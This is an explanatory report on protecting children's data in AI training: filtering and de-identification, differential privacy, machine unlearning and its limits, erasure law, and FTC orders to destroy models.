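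To compare ages without using today's children's writing, the researchers could ask adults to donate essays they wrote at twelve and to write new ones on the same topics. Each pair would have the same author, who could consent to the use of both. The researchers would insert an invented name and school into every essay, along with a random six-digit number that the model would have only a one-in-a-million chance of guessing. Some essays would appear once in the training set and others 10 or 100 times.

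Following Knolle and colleagues, they would then train 200 small models, each on a random half of the essays, and calculate how exposed each essay is:

exposure = Φ((mean score with it − mean score without it) / √(variance with it + variance without it))

The score measures how well a model predicts the essay, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into an AUC. If the mean scores are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the exposure is Φ(1), or about 0.84. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) shows that different attacks detect different records, so the researchers should use several. They should also test extraction by prompting each model with the text that comes before the number.

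Researchers would need to compare the age groups twice, first on the original essays and then on essays matched for length and for how unusual the text is. If a gap appeared only in the first comparison, it would mean that children's records are more exposed because their writing is unusual. Reporting only the matched result would hide a real risk to the children.

The main difficulty is the number of essays needed. Distinguishing a 2% extraction rate from a 4% rate in a single model, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, would take about 1,100 essays in each group. Distinguishing 0.2% from 0.4%, which is closer to the situation of a child named on one page, would take almost 12,000 per group. Essays from decades ago would also lack today's slang, and results from small models would have to be extrapolated to commercial ones. A developer could avoid that extrapolation by adding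 half of the essays to the training data of a large model it already planned to train and keeping the other half out for comparison.

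## Can children's data be kept out, and what does a model lose without it?

A model can't memorize a photo it never trained on, so the most direct way to protect Maya is to remove her picture before training. To do this for every child, a developer must first find the pictures that show children. Nobody can check billions of images by hand, so developers use software, which misses some children and discards many pictures of adults.

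### Finding children in a collection of images

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 automatic detectors of children in images. Some used only the picture, for example by estimating the age of each face, some used only the caption, and the rest used both. They counted anyone under 18 as a child, and included drawings and pictures that show only part of a body.

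The table compares detectors with human labels for about 10,000 web images of people from CC3M, a collection of captioned images. For each type of detector, it shows the one that found the most children. The labels come from *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025), which mentions that filtering could protect privacy by stopping models from reproducing the likeness of real children.

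| What the detector uses | Child images found | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Picture | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Picture and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |

The combined detector uses a model that accepts images to check whether the picture shows a child, and also searches the caption for 556 words and phrases. The search matches them even inside longer words, so "celebration" counts as a mention of a child because it contains "brat". The detector removed 27.2% of all images in CC3M, although only about 7% show children, so roughly three in four of the removed images showed no child.

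Creţu and colleagues also filtered LAION-Face, a set of 34.3 million images with faces that belongs to the same family as LAION-5B. The most sensitive detector for these images would have taken an estimated 11,920 days and $23,400, so they used the cheaper one from the CC3M test. It found 87.3% of the child images here, and the number left is:

children left = images × share that show a child × share missed

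34.33 million × 11.9% × 12.7% ≈ 519,000

Commercial image generators train on far larger collections. If 7% of about 2.3 billion images show children and the detector misses 6.1% of those, nearly 10 million pictures of children would remain. Checking all 2.3 billion images one after another would take more than ten years, though a company with enough machines could do it faster.

CommonPool's curators kept the people in their images but blurred the faces. Their models did about as well on standard tests with blurring as without it. But according to Hong and colleagues, the software the curators chose found only 90.5% of faces in the curators' own comparison, while a commercial service from Amazon found 93.8%. The published table also includes the positions of faces, which makes them easier to collect, and blurring leaves the captions unchanged.

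### What a filtered image model loses

Child-safety groups support filtering because image models can combine what they learned from separate pictures, a concern that has little to do with privacy. A model trained on ordinary photos of children and on adult sexual content may be able to generate sexual images of children, even if its training set contained no abuse images. Removing known abuse images, as LAION did, is therefore not enough. The online-safety organisations Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend that developers remove depictions of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

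A developer could instead keep children in the training data and remove the sexual content, which would also separate the two. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove children because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit". Removing every person would be safer still, but an earlier team that tried it ended up with a model that couldn't draw people.

Creţu and colleagues trained models with Stable Diffusion's design on CC3M and LAION-Face, with and without filtering. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested the models on a harmless subject, children wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering gave limited protection to closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, and none to open models, whose weights anyone can download.

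The filtered models could still draw children, but made them look at least six years older. Human raters judged the average child to be about seven and a half in the unfiltered models' pictures and about 15 in the filtered models'. One likely reason is that older teenagers look like adults, so the detector misses more of them.

Filtering also affected generated images of things other than children. The model trained on filtered LAION-Face had more trouble generating playgrounds. Every image in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in playground photos are mostly children's, so the filter probably removed most of those photos. The CC3M model did not have this problem, since more than half of CC3M's images show no people.

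Both filtered models drew older-looking mothers than before. The LAION-Face model also drew women and mothers more often as paintings or other stylised images instead of photographs. The filter probably removed images of younger women more often than those of older women, because detectors may mistake young women for girls and many photos of mothers include a child.

The researchers then tried filters that wrongly flagged fewer images but found slightly fewer children. With these filters, the model trained on LAION-Face no longer drew mothers as older or women as more stylised, but the model trained on CC3M now drew fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers. A standard measure of overall image quality changed significantly in only two cases, so a developer who relied on it would miss most of these losses. Creţu and colleagues expect larger datasets to make playgrounds easier to draw again,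 but not to correct the ages, because a filter that removes some kinds of women more than others skews a dataset of any size.

### Removing children from text

A developer can keep a text document and delete the words that identify someone. The simplest method searches for patterns, such as the format of an email address or phone number. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) tested this on a small workflow that turns CVs into profiles. Pattern matching caught 88.9% of the personal details but missed every name it had not been given in advance. Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that combines pattern matching with software trained to recognise names, caught everything.

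Pupils' chats are messier than CVs. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,000 online maths tutoring sessions from a US platform that had already cleaned them with Presidio. The students' ages are unclear, but some mentioned their school grade, so many were probably minors. The audit found 201 messages that still contained personal details, including 159 names, 23 grade levels, eight ages and two schools. Presidio could catch "hey Olivia" but miss the lower-case "hey olivia".

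It also deleted too much. Of the 4,648 messages it altered, 3,015 contained at least one wrong deletion. In one, it apparently mistook the decimals in the answer to 9351 ÷ 7 for a driving licence number. A model trained on such transcripts would learn from many sums with the numbers missing. *Redact or Keep?* (2026) describes the same problem with names. "Riemann" should stay in "Riemann sums" but be removed if a pupil is called Maria Riemann.

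Zhou and colleagues measured the tools with a score that combines precision (the share of deletions that were right) and recall (the share of personal details found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Presidio scored 0.379, while a language model scored 0.821 when its instructions included a warning about mathematics and marked the math-heavy passages. But a school that used a commercial model this way would have to send the uncleaned chats to another company.

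Deleting names and numbers may still leave a child recognisable. Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025), in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, treat any word that appears in only one person's documents as an indirect identifier. If only one pupil in a set of essays writes about keeping alpacas, the word "alpacas" identifies her just as her surname does. Using medical and legal text, they trained a model to predict only words that at least two people had used, which protected privacy better than removing names alone. The identifiers repeated most often leaked most. They did not test children's writing, where a rare hobby or an unusual misspelling could also identify the writer.

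Developers can also block whole websites, but lists of children's sites are unreliable. *Targeted and Troublesome* (2023), a study of advertising to children, started with 1,264 sites that a commercial service had put in categories related to children. A manual check found that 68.6% of them were not directed at children, which left 396. Even a perfect list would block mostly the wrong text, because adults write most of what appears on children's sites. It would remove the storybook but leave the river article on a school's website and the father's caption in a photo album.

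A company could leave out of its training data the chats from every account that its age prediction system marks as a minor's. If the system misses 12% of minors, as OpenAI's reportedly did at one point, those minors' chats would stay in. The company could be much stricter when excluding chats than when limiting accounts, because an adult wrongly flagged would lose nothing if the only effect were that the company didn't train on their conversations.

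### Removing some details can expose others

Each of these methods removes most, but not all, personal details. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, tested what happens to the details that remain. They inserted email addresses from Enron into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on it. They then gave the model 25,000 prompts, noted which addresses it produced, deleted those from the training data and fine-tuned the original model again.

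The retrained model produced addresses that the old one had not, so the onion effect that Carlini and colleagues found in labelled pictures also occurs in language models. The same prompts stopped yielding new addresses only after four rounds of deletion and retraining. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect. To check whether this was chance, the researchers also retrained five models without deleting anything, and these revealed fewer new addresses. The newly exposed addresses were probably close to memorized from the start, since the first model could already predict them more easily than those that never came out.

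Adding addresses caused leaks too. A model fine-tuned on all the addresses leaked 283, while one fine-tuned on half of them leaked 57. In some cases, of the addresses found in both a smaller and a larger set, the model trained on the larger set leaked more than seven times as many. The experiments used different methods to choose the model's next tokens, so they don't show exactly how the risks of adding and removing addresses compare. They suggest that a company should remove as many children's details as it can before training, then test again for those that remain, because the new model may leak records that the old one didn't. The people in these emails were adults, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with children's details.

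### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change a model, protects every record without anyone having to find the children. *Private Uniform Language Generation* (2026) gives the usual definition:

Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ

Here A is the training procedure, which involves some randomness, and S and S′ are training sets that differ in one record. O is any set of possible results. Suppose S contains the message in which the girl mentions her parents' separation, S′ does not, and O is the set of all models that would repeat it. If ε is 2, then e^ε is about 7.4. If the chance of getting such a model without her message is one in a million, then with her message it is at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ, a tiny extra allowance. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

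To get this guarantee, developers change the way the weights move. Ordinary training lets an unusual example pull hard on the weights. Private training calculates each example's pull separately and shrinks it if it exceeds a limit C:

limited pull = pull × min(1, C ÷ size of the pull)

The software then adds up the limited pulls, adds random noise and divides by the number of examples. The limit stops the girl's message from having a large effect, and the noise hides the small effect it still has. Because the software adds the same amount of noise however many examples there are, private training works best with very large batches.

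*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion weights that Google pretrained with differential privacy. The model trained on the same 13-trillion-token mixture as Gemma 2, with about 518,000 passages in each step. Its ε, which limits privacy loss, is at most 2. Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it never produced the next 50, even approximately. Every ordinary Gemma model had memorized some passages.

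Quality dropped to about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. The last row of the table comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had the models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim.

| Test | VaultGemma (private) | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights (ordinary) | GPT-2 XL (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
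| Easy school science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Picking the likely end of a passage | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims in science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

GPT-2 XL had never seen the science articles, because people wrote them after its release, while VaultGemma probably trained on them.

Fine-tuning with differential privacy has similar drawbacks. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on articles about recent AI products. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the model's claims about those products were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning gave 33.8% with ε at 16 and 31.6% with ε at 8, the stricter setting, at which the model had apparently learned nothing new about the products.

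Another of their experiments helps explain why. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, in 15 passes through the data. Without privacy protection, the model learned a fact that appeared once per pass. With ε at 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and with ε at 13 or lower the model learned none of them even at that rate. The method suppresses rare information whether it is private, like a pupil's address, or useful. The private models also tended to state something false about the facts they had failed to learn. A tutoring chatbot trained this way might reveal less about its pupils but get more facts wrong.

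### Why copies weaken the guarantee

Differential privacy would protect the boy rescued from the flood much less than the girl with one message. The guarantee covers one record, and for k copies of that record ε becomes k times as large. With ε at 2, the limit on how much more likely a result can become when the copies are included rises from a factor of 7.4 for one copy to about 400 for three and 1.2 million for seven. For 300 copies of a news story, the limit is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection. The actual effect may be far smaller than these limits, but the guarantee no longer rules out a leak.

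A page that appears only once on the web can still be repeated in training. VaultGemma's developers sampled some documents up to seven times to give better sources more weight, though fewer than three times for most sources. They counted each repeat as a separate record. A record was a passage of 1,024 tokens, not a person, so a girl's long chat history would span many records.

Developers can set the privacy unit to a whole account. But *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, notes that fully protecting a person would require every example to list everyone it concerns, which datasets almost never do. For example, a girl's parents' separation might come up in her own chats, her mother's and her best friend's. Account-level protection would still cover this information, but more weakly.

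### A penalty instead of noise

Some researchers have looked for cheaper protection without a guarantee. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, split the training data in half and train one model on each half. While the main model trains, they penalise it for any token that it predicts much better than the other model does:

new loss = −ln p + w × max(0, ln p − ln p′ − t)

Here p is the main model's probability for the correct token, p′ is the other model's, t is the tolerated difference and w is the strength of the penalty. Spelling and grammar appear in both halves, so both models learn them and no penalty applies. A pupil's phone number appears in only one half, so the penalty applies to it even if no one has marked it as sensitive.

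They tested the method on student essays that contained real names and contact details. The essays seem to come from an online course, so many of the writers were probably adults. The penalty brought memorization close to that of a model that had never seen the essays, with little loss of quality. Differential privacy did the same but lost most of the improvement from fine-tuning. However, the penalty method trains the main model on only half the data, and an attacker who knows about it might do better than the attacks in the study.

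### Leave children out, or include some?

The first reason to leave children's data out is that nobody is in a good position to consent for them. Image generators trained on pictures of children could also combine children with sexual content. Language models have not been shown to benefit from children's own writing, and text that adults write for children may be a good enough substitute.

The case for including some children's data rests on the products children use. Speech recognisers make markedly more mistakes with children, and fine-tuning on children's recordings reduces those mistakes. *Redact or Keep?* describes real tutoring conversations as a rich source for research because they capture how students learn, and dialogue invented by an adult may not contain the mistakes a ten-year-old makes. Those who favour inclusion can also point out that exclusion is never complete. A filter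 that misses 6% of children's pictures leaves millions of them in the dataset without anyone's permission.

Much of this disagreement disappears when both sides discuss the same kind of data. The argument for exclusion is stronger for a general image generator trained on scraped photos, because it has little need for real children's faces and its developer couldn't ask the families for permission. But the lost playgrounds and the older mothers still matter, and a company that makes picture-book software might do better removing the sexual content and using drawings of children. Speech data has a stronger argument for inclusion, because no adult voice sounds like a five-year-old's and a company can ask parents before it records anyone.

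A company that trains on children's data with consent should not include only a few children. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 examples, 1% of which contained a secret number that the models could only memorize. The models memorized these numbers far more than when they trained on the same few examples alone, because learning the other 99% took several more passes through the data, and each pass repeated the secrets. The difference disappeared when 5% to 10% of the examples contained secrets. Across all their tests, models memorized less of each example when they had more examples to learn from. The test with secret numbers used synthetic job applications, but 20 five-year-olds in a speech dataset of mostly adults would be in a similar position to the 1%.

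## Can a trained model be made to forget a child?

Suppose the girl with the fractions homework turns eighteen and wants her old chats deleted, including the message about her parents' separation. Maya, also grown up, finds the photo of her first day at school in a public dataset. Both can ask for their data to be deleted.

Under COPPA, parents can review the information a company has collected from their child and withdraw consent to its further use, as Duffourc, Gerke and Kollnig explain in a comparison of US and EU privacy law. The GDPR's right to erasure, in Article 17, can cover Maya's photo, which COPPA does not. Under one of the GDPR's recitals, this right is especially relevant to people who consented as children without fully understanding the risks, and they can still use it as adults. A company normally has one month to respond to a request, or up to three if the request is complex.

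### From the request to the dataset

The girl can prove who she is by signing in to her account. A parent without her password has to show that he is her parent. Maya's case is harder, because the developer that scraped her photo has no account for her. She would have to show that she is the six-year-old in the picture, perhaps by sending an identity document and a recent photo. The developer would then hold more information about her.

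The next step is to find every copy. A company can look up the girl's own chats by account, but her mother and her best friend may have written about the separation in their own chats. In a scraped dataset, a developer can search captions for "Maya" and "Hillside Primary", but this misses copies with other captions. Searching by face would mean running face recognition on everyone in the dataset to find one person.

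Someone also has to decide what counts as her data. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, ask whether a deletion request should cover only photos of the person alone, or also family photos and photos with her in the background. If the parents of the boy beside Maya ask for deletion, the developer must drop her photo as well or blur him out of it.

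Once the developer has a list of the rows to remove, deleting them is easy. But as with LAION's clean-up, the deletion affects only later downloads and later training.

### What the companies offer

In 2025 the main chatbot companies let users delete their chats, with exceptions. OpenAI erased deleted chats within 30 days unless it had a legal or security reason to keep them or had already separated them from the account. Once Google's human reviewers had read a chat, the company kept it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it. Anthropic said that it would leave deleted chats out of future training, but that switching training off would not affect models it had already trained.

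People whose details came from the web had fewer options. In its privacy policy, OpenAI invited them to request corrections but warned that the complexity of its models might make a correction impossible, in which case they could ask for their information to be removed from ChatGPT's output. Meta had a form for people whose data it had obtained from third parties, and it asked some of them for examples of its AI revealing their details. A family asked for this would in effect have to get the AI to reveal their child's details before the company would act.

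None of these companies seems to have promised to remove one person's data from a trained model. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained about OpenAI on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else about the person.

### Are the weights personal data?

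If a model's weights contain personal data, a refusal of this kind may break the law. The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hamburg (HmbBfDI) thinks weights do not contain personal data. The commissioner's discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), uses the example of the name "Mia Müller", which software splits into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". In training, the model learns that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does, which would complete the German word "Mühe" (effort). The commissioner considers this a pattern in the language rather than a fact about Mia.

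The paper also argues that the EU's highest court has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle numbers as personal data because each points to a particular person, which tokens do not. In the commissioner's view, extraction attacks don't change this, because the court considers only means of identification that are lawful and take reasonable effort. A person could therefore demand erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not of anything in the model. Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called the finding controversial.

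By the argument about tokens, an ordinary text file would not contain personal data either. A text file with Mia's address in it consists of codes for single letters, none of which identifies her. The file is still personal data because a computer can reassemble the address from those codes, and a model can do the same with a passage it has memorized. The commissioner is right that no key can restore the whole training set the way a key restores an encrypted file, but a child who wants her own message removed is asking only about that message.

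The point about effort is stronger. The commissioner notes that the $200 Nasr and colleagues spent extracting text from ChatGPT covered only the queries, not the expertise or the nine terabytes of text they needed for comparison. They needed that text to prove that the passages were real, but a classmate who recognises the girl's story does not need it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) took a different view five months later. Its *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) says that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so regulators must judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that someone could extract that person's data from the model or that a query could produce it, even by accident. Regulators should consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, and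 a model that the public can download needs more testing than one that only employees can access.

If the model fails that test, the GDPR applies to it. People can ask for deletion of data that a company processed unlawfully, and a regulator can order a company to erase part of a dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. The opinion also lists voluntary measures that could help a developer justify its training. A developer could wait between collecting data and using it, to give people time to object, or let people report data the model has memorized, along with the prompt that reveals it.

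Other regulators and commentators are divided. In 2025 Germany's federal data protection commissioner said that complete anonymization of AI models is generally not reliably possible, and asked the public how erasure could work inside a model, according to Roccia's *A view from Brussels*. The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), arguing that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who sees the output, so the same model could contain personal data for one user and not for another.

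*LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, a US research group, takes the opposite view from the EDPB. It argues that models hold probabilities, not records, that memorization is rare, and that US law generally attaches liability to collecting, misusing or disclosing data, not to numbers in a model. To show that memorization is rare, it divides the 604 passages confirmed in the GPT-2 attack by all 600,000 samples, although the researchers checked only 1,800 of them. The brief has better support for its claim that people with many pages about them online, like the boy rescued from the flood, are most at risk.

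The legal answer therefore depends on facts that a developer can partly measure, such as how many copies of a child's details were in the training set, how large the model is and who can access the weights. An output filter helps only when people use the model through the company's service. If anyone can download the model, the EDPB's test also covers what people could extract directly from the weights.

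*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) argues that the law requires less than most computer scientists assume. Anonymized data is no longer personal data, so a company could satisfy the right to erasure by anonymizing a record instead of removing its influence on the model. The paper proposes protecting the data before training, so the privacy guarantee is already in place when someone requests erasure. This would help only with future models, not those already trained on the girl's words.

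### Exact unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training set. The obvious method is to delete the record and train again from the beginning. The result will not match the old model weight for weight even apart from the missing record, because training starts from random numbers and takes the data in random order. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) therefore compares the whole range of models that each process could produce. In the notation used earlier for differential privacy, unlearning a record x is exact if, for every set of possible models O:

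Pr[U(A(S), S, x) ∈ O] = Pr[A(S without x) ∈ O]

Here A is the training procedure, S is the training set and U is the unlearning procedure, which starts from the trained model. The equation means that nobody could tell from the finished model whether the company had unlearned the girl's message or had never used it.

Retraining passes this test by definition, but it is expensive. Suppose a training run costs $50 million and takes three months. A company that retrained for each month's batch of requests would spend $600 million a year, and each new model would be ready only at the end of the longest period the GDPR allows.

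Sharded training, which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in 2021 under the name SISA, makes exact unlearning cheaper. Take a company with chats from 1,000 accounts:

1. It splits the accounts at random into 10 parts of 100. The girl's account is in part 4.
2. It trains a separate model on each part, so only model 4 sees her chats.
3. To answer a question, it runs all 10 models and averages their predictions.
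4. When she asks for deletion, it removes her chats from part 4 and trains model 4 again on the other 99 accounts.

The other nine models never saw her chats and can stay as they are, so the company pays a tenth of the cost of full retraining. The saving shrinks when several requests arrive together, because they fall into different parts. With m parts and r requests, the average number of parts to retrain is:

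m × (1 − (1 − 1/m)^r)

| Requests handled together | Parts to retrain, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 9.9 |

The formula applies to copies as well as requests. If seven web pages carry a child's details and the developer spreads them at random across the 10 parts, it will have to retrain about five of the 10 models to remove them. Every part would contain some of the 300 news stories about the boy. Developers can avoid this with chats by keeping each account's data in one part, but nobody can group web pages by child in the same way.

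Each model also learns from only a tenth of the data, and the company must run 10 models for every answer. Cooper and colleagues point out that developers have to choose such a method before training. Nobody can apply it afterwards to a model like Llama 3, which Meta trained in the ordinary way.

### Approximate unlearning

Most research now tries to adjust the finished model. Some methods come with a proof that the result is close to a retrained model, while the rest rely on tests. Cooper and colleagues note that almost all of the proofs are for simpler models than chatbots.

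One approach runs training backwards, moving each weight in the direction that raises the loss on the girl's message:

new weight = old weight + η × (rate at which the loss on her message rises with that weight)

Each training step that raises the loss on a child's message makes the message less probable. But the loss has no upper limit, and the message consists of ordinary English words, so the model can also lose much of its ability to write. Developers therefore combine this method with ordinary training on the remaining data.

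A company can also train the model to answer questions about the girl with "I don't know", or disrupt its internal calculations when the subject comes up. Finally, it can filter the model's output to stop certain names or passages from reaching the user. Filtering is the cheapest option, but it removes nothing from the weights.

*Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks* (Choi and Na, 2023) compares several unlearning methods on photographs that include children. Choi and Na trained a model to sort faces of people in South Korea into eight age groups, the youngest from birth to six, and then had it forget certain people. They tested the result by training an attacker to tell photos of the forgotten people from photos the model had never seen, a task on which guessing scores 50%.

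| Model | Correct age group | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 71% |
| Retrained without these people | 49% | 54% |
| More ordinary training on everyone else | 61% | 71% |
| Raising the loss on these people | 40% | 55% |
| Both combined | 56% | 60% |
| SCRUB, a more elaborate method | 60% | 64% |

Raising the model's loss on the data of the people to be forgotten hid them about as well as retraining without that data did, but it damaged the model more than the other methods did. The methods that kept the model accurate left more traces of those people. Continuing to train on everyone else's data did not hide them at all.

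This seems to be the closest any unlearning test has come to children's data. Choi and Na report one score for all ages, so their test does not show whether children are harder to forget than adults. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) used the same photographs, again to train an age classifier. No unlearning test seems to have used minors' chats, school writing or recorded speech.

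### Does the data come back?

Two tests from 2024 became standard for measuring forgetting in language models. TOFU has questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. The authors don't exist, so the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. MUSE uses news articles and the Harry Potter books, and measures whether the model can still recite a text and whether it can still answer questions about it.

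Many methods did well on such tests until researchers compressed the models. Compression, or quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model runs on a cheaper computer. Four bits allow only 16 possible values. If these values are 0.05 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.312 to 0.318, both numbers round to 0.30, so compression cancels the change. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains that if this happens to enough weights, the compressed model behaves much like the model before unlearning.

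On the MUSE news articles, unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the material they were meant to forget. After compression to four bits, they had about 54%, according to *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026). The increase also matters legally. People often compress models for ordinary reasons, so it is hard to argue that compression is not a means "reasonably likely to be used" under the EDPB's test.

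Newer methods hold up better under compression. The one in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) scored 19.4 for remaining knowledge of the news articles before compression and 28.8 after. On the Harry Potter books, its score did not rise. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) tested 150 unlearned models and separated those that recovered knowledge after compression from those that compression had damaged, since a damaged model can appear to have forgotten more.

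The other common test is relearning, in which researchers briefly train the model again and see what forgotten information returns. *BLADE* (2026) reports the best forgetting score of eight methods on a TOFU test, 0.01 compared with 1.34 for raising the loss alone (lower is better). But one more pass over the forgotten data weakened the forgetting.

That attack is a weak test of privacy, because any model will learn what it is trained on, and an attacker who already has the girl's messages doesn't need to recover them. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) describes a fairer version for models that handle text and images. The tester retrains the model on some of the forgotten material and asks about the rest. If retraining on one of the girl's messages lets the model complete the others, they were still in the weights.

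*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation of why forgotten material returns. A model turns each passage into a long list of numbers that varies mostly along a few main directions. Existing unlearning methods mainly change those directions, and a little training reverses the changes. Changes along the minor directions last longer. *RepSelect* (2026) describes a method that was tested against compression and further training on harmless documents, and neither raised the probability of a forgotten answer by more than 0.1 points. The test used hazardous biology, a broad subject covered by many documents, rather than the details of one person.

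### What unlearning cannot do

Cooper and colleagues argue that people expect unlearning both to remove data from a model and to control what the model outputs, but that doing one does not ensure the other. In their example, a company retrains a model without a phone number, and the new model may still guess the number, as it might guess Leah Okafor's email address.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, largely agree. They want to reserve “unlearning” for methods that aim to match a retrained model, and to use other names for refusing, suppressing and editing. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, go further and question whether the technical methods suit the ethical goals.

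*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) accepts that lawmakers cannot demand the impossible, and treats this as a reason to improve the methods so that the law can demand more. Suppression can also be what a person needs. When the EU's highest court ruled on Google's search results in 2019, it required the company to hide links from people searching in the EU, not to delete the information behind them. If the boy from the flood wants strangers to stop getting his story from a chatbot, a good filter gives him most of what he wants, but it wouldn't resolve an objection from the girl that a company trained on her chats without valid consent.

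### One child's request

Unlearning tests are usually easier than real requests. In *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026), a face recogniser had to forget one of 200 people, each with more than 500 photos. Methods that could also use everyone else's photos easily matched retraining, while those limited to that person's photos struggled. Maya may have only one photo in the training data, and the developer may no longer have the rest of the dataset in the same form. Membership tests also miss most single records, so a mother who is told that a model has forgotten her daughter has almost no way to check.

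Filtering a chatbot's output by name causes problems whether the name is common or rare. A filter that blocks "Emma Smith" would stop the chatbot from discussing thousands of people. In late 2024 ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", a name many people share, and OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Blocking "Leah Okafor" would affect hardly anyone else, but stopping at one rare name reveals that something about that person is being hidden. The filter also needs a list of blocked names, which would be a register of children who asked to be forgotten.

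Related facts can also survive. If a developer removes every article that names the boy, others may still describe a nine-year-old rescued from a certain village on a certain night, and a neighbour's blog may give his name. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports that current methods do not meet the original definition of unlearning when the remaining data includes similar items.

Most unlearning methods create a privacy risk because they need the data they are supposed to remove. A company using one has to keep the girl's messages until it has finished unlearning them. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* proposes keeping only some information recorded during training, so that the company can delete the messages immediately.

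Anyone who can compare the model before and after a deletion may also learn what was removed. If a class of 30 has an average mark of 60, and the average rises to 61 when one pupil's record is deleted, her mark was 30 × 60 − 29 × 61 = 31. Deletion can put other people's data at risk too. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few records can have them deleted and use the results to reconstruct nearly everyone else's. The proof covers specially constructed tasks, not chatbots, but it applies even when the model is perfectly retrained without the deleted records.

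All of this assumes that the developer still controls the model. Once the developer has published the weights, anyone may have a copy, and nobody can ensure that what the model learned about a child is removed from every copy. The developer can publish a cleaned version and ask people to switch, but they can keep the old one.

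## What have regulators ordered done with models trained on children's data?

A regulator can avoid the difficulties of unlearning by ordering a company to destroy the whole model, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The regulator has to prove only that the company built the model with data it had no right to use, not that the weights still hold a particular child's words. The FTC, which enforces the US children's privacy rule, has required this in several settlements.

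| Company | Data | What the order required for models | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Faces in the photos of an app's users, whatever their age | Destroy them within 90 days | None |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Weight, food and activity records of under-13s | Destroy them within 90 days | $1.5 million |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Names, birth dates and contact details of under-13s at school | Destroy them within 90 days | $6 million, suspended because the company could not pay |
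| Amazon (Alexa), 2023 | Voice recordings of under-13s | Stop training on data that Amazon had to delete | $25 million |

### Everalbum and the first deletion clause

Everalbum ran Ever, an app that stored people's photos and videos. In 2017 it added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them. The FTC alleged that the company then extracted millions of faces from users' photos, combined them with faces from public datasets, and used the combined data to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them.

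The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the biometric information of Ever's users. Everalbum had to confirm the destruction in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, and could keep a copy only where the law or a government agency required it, for instance as evidence in a lawsuit. The company could keep a user's face embedding, the list of numbers that describes a face, if the user consented, but this exception did not apply to models.

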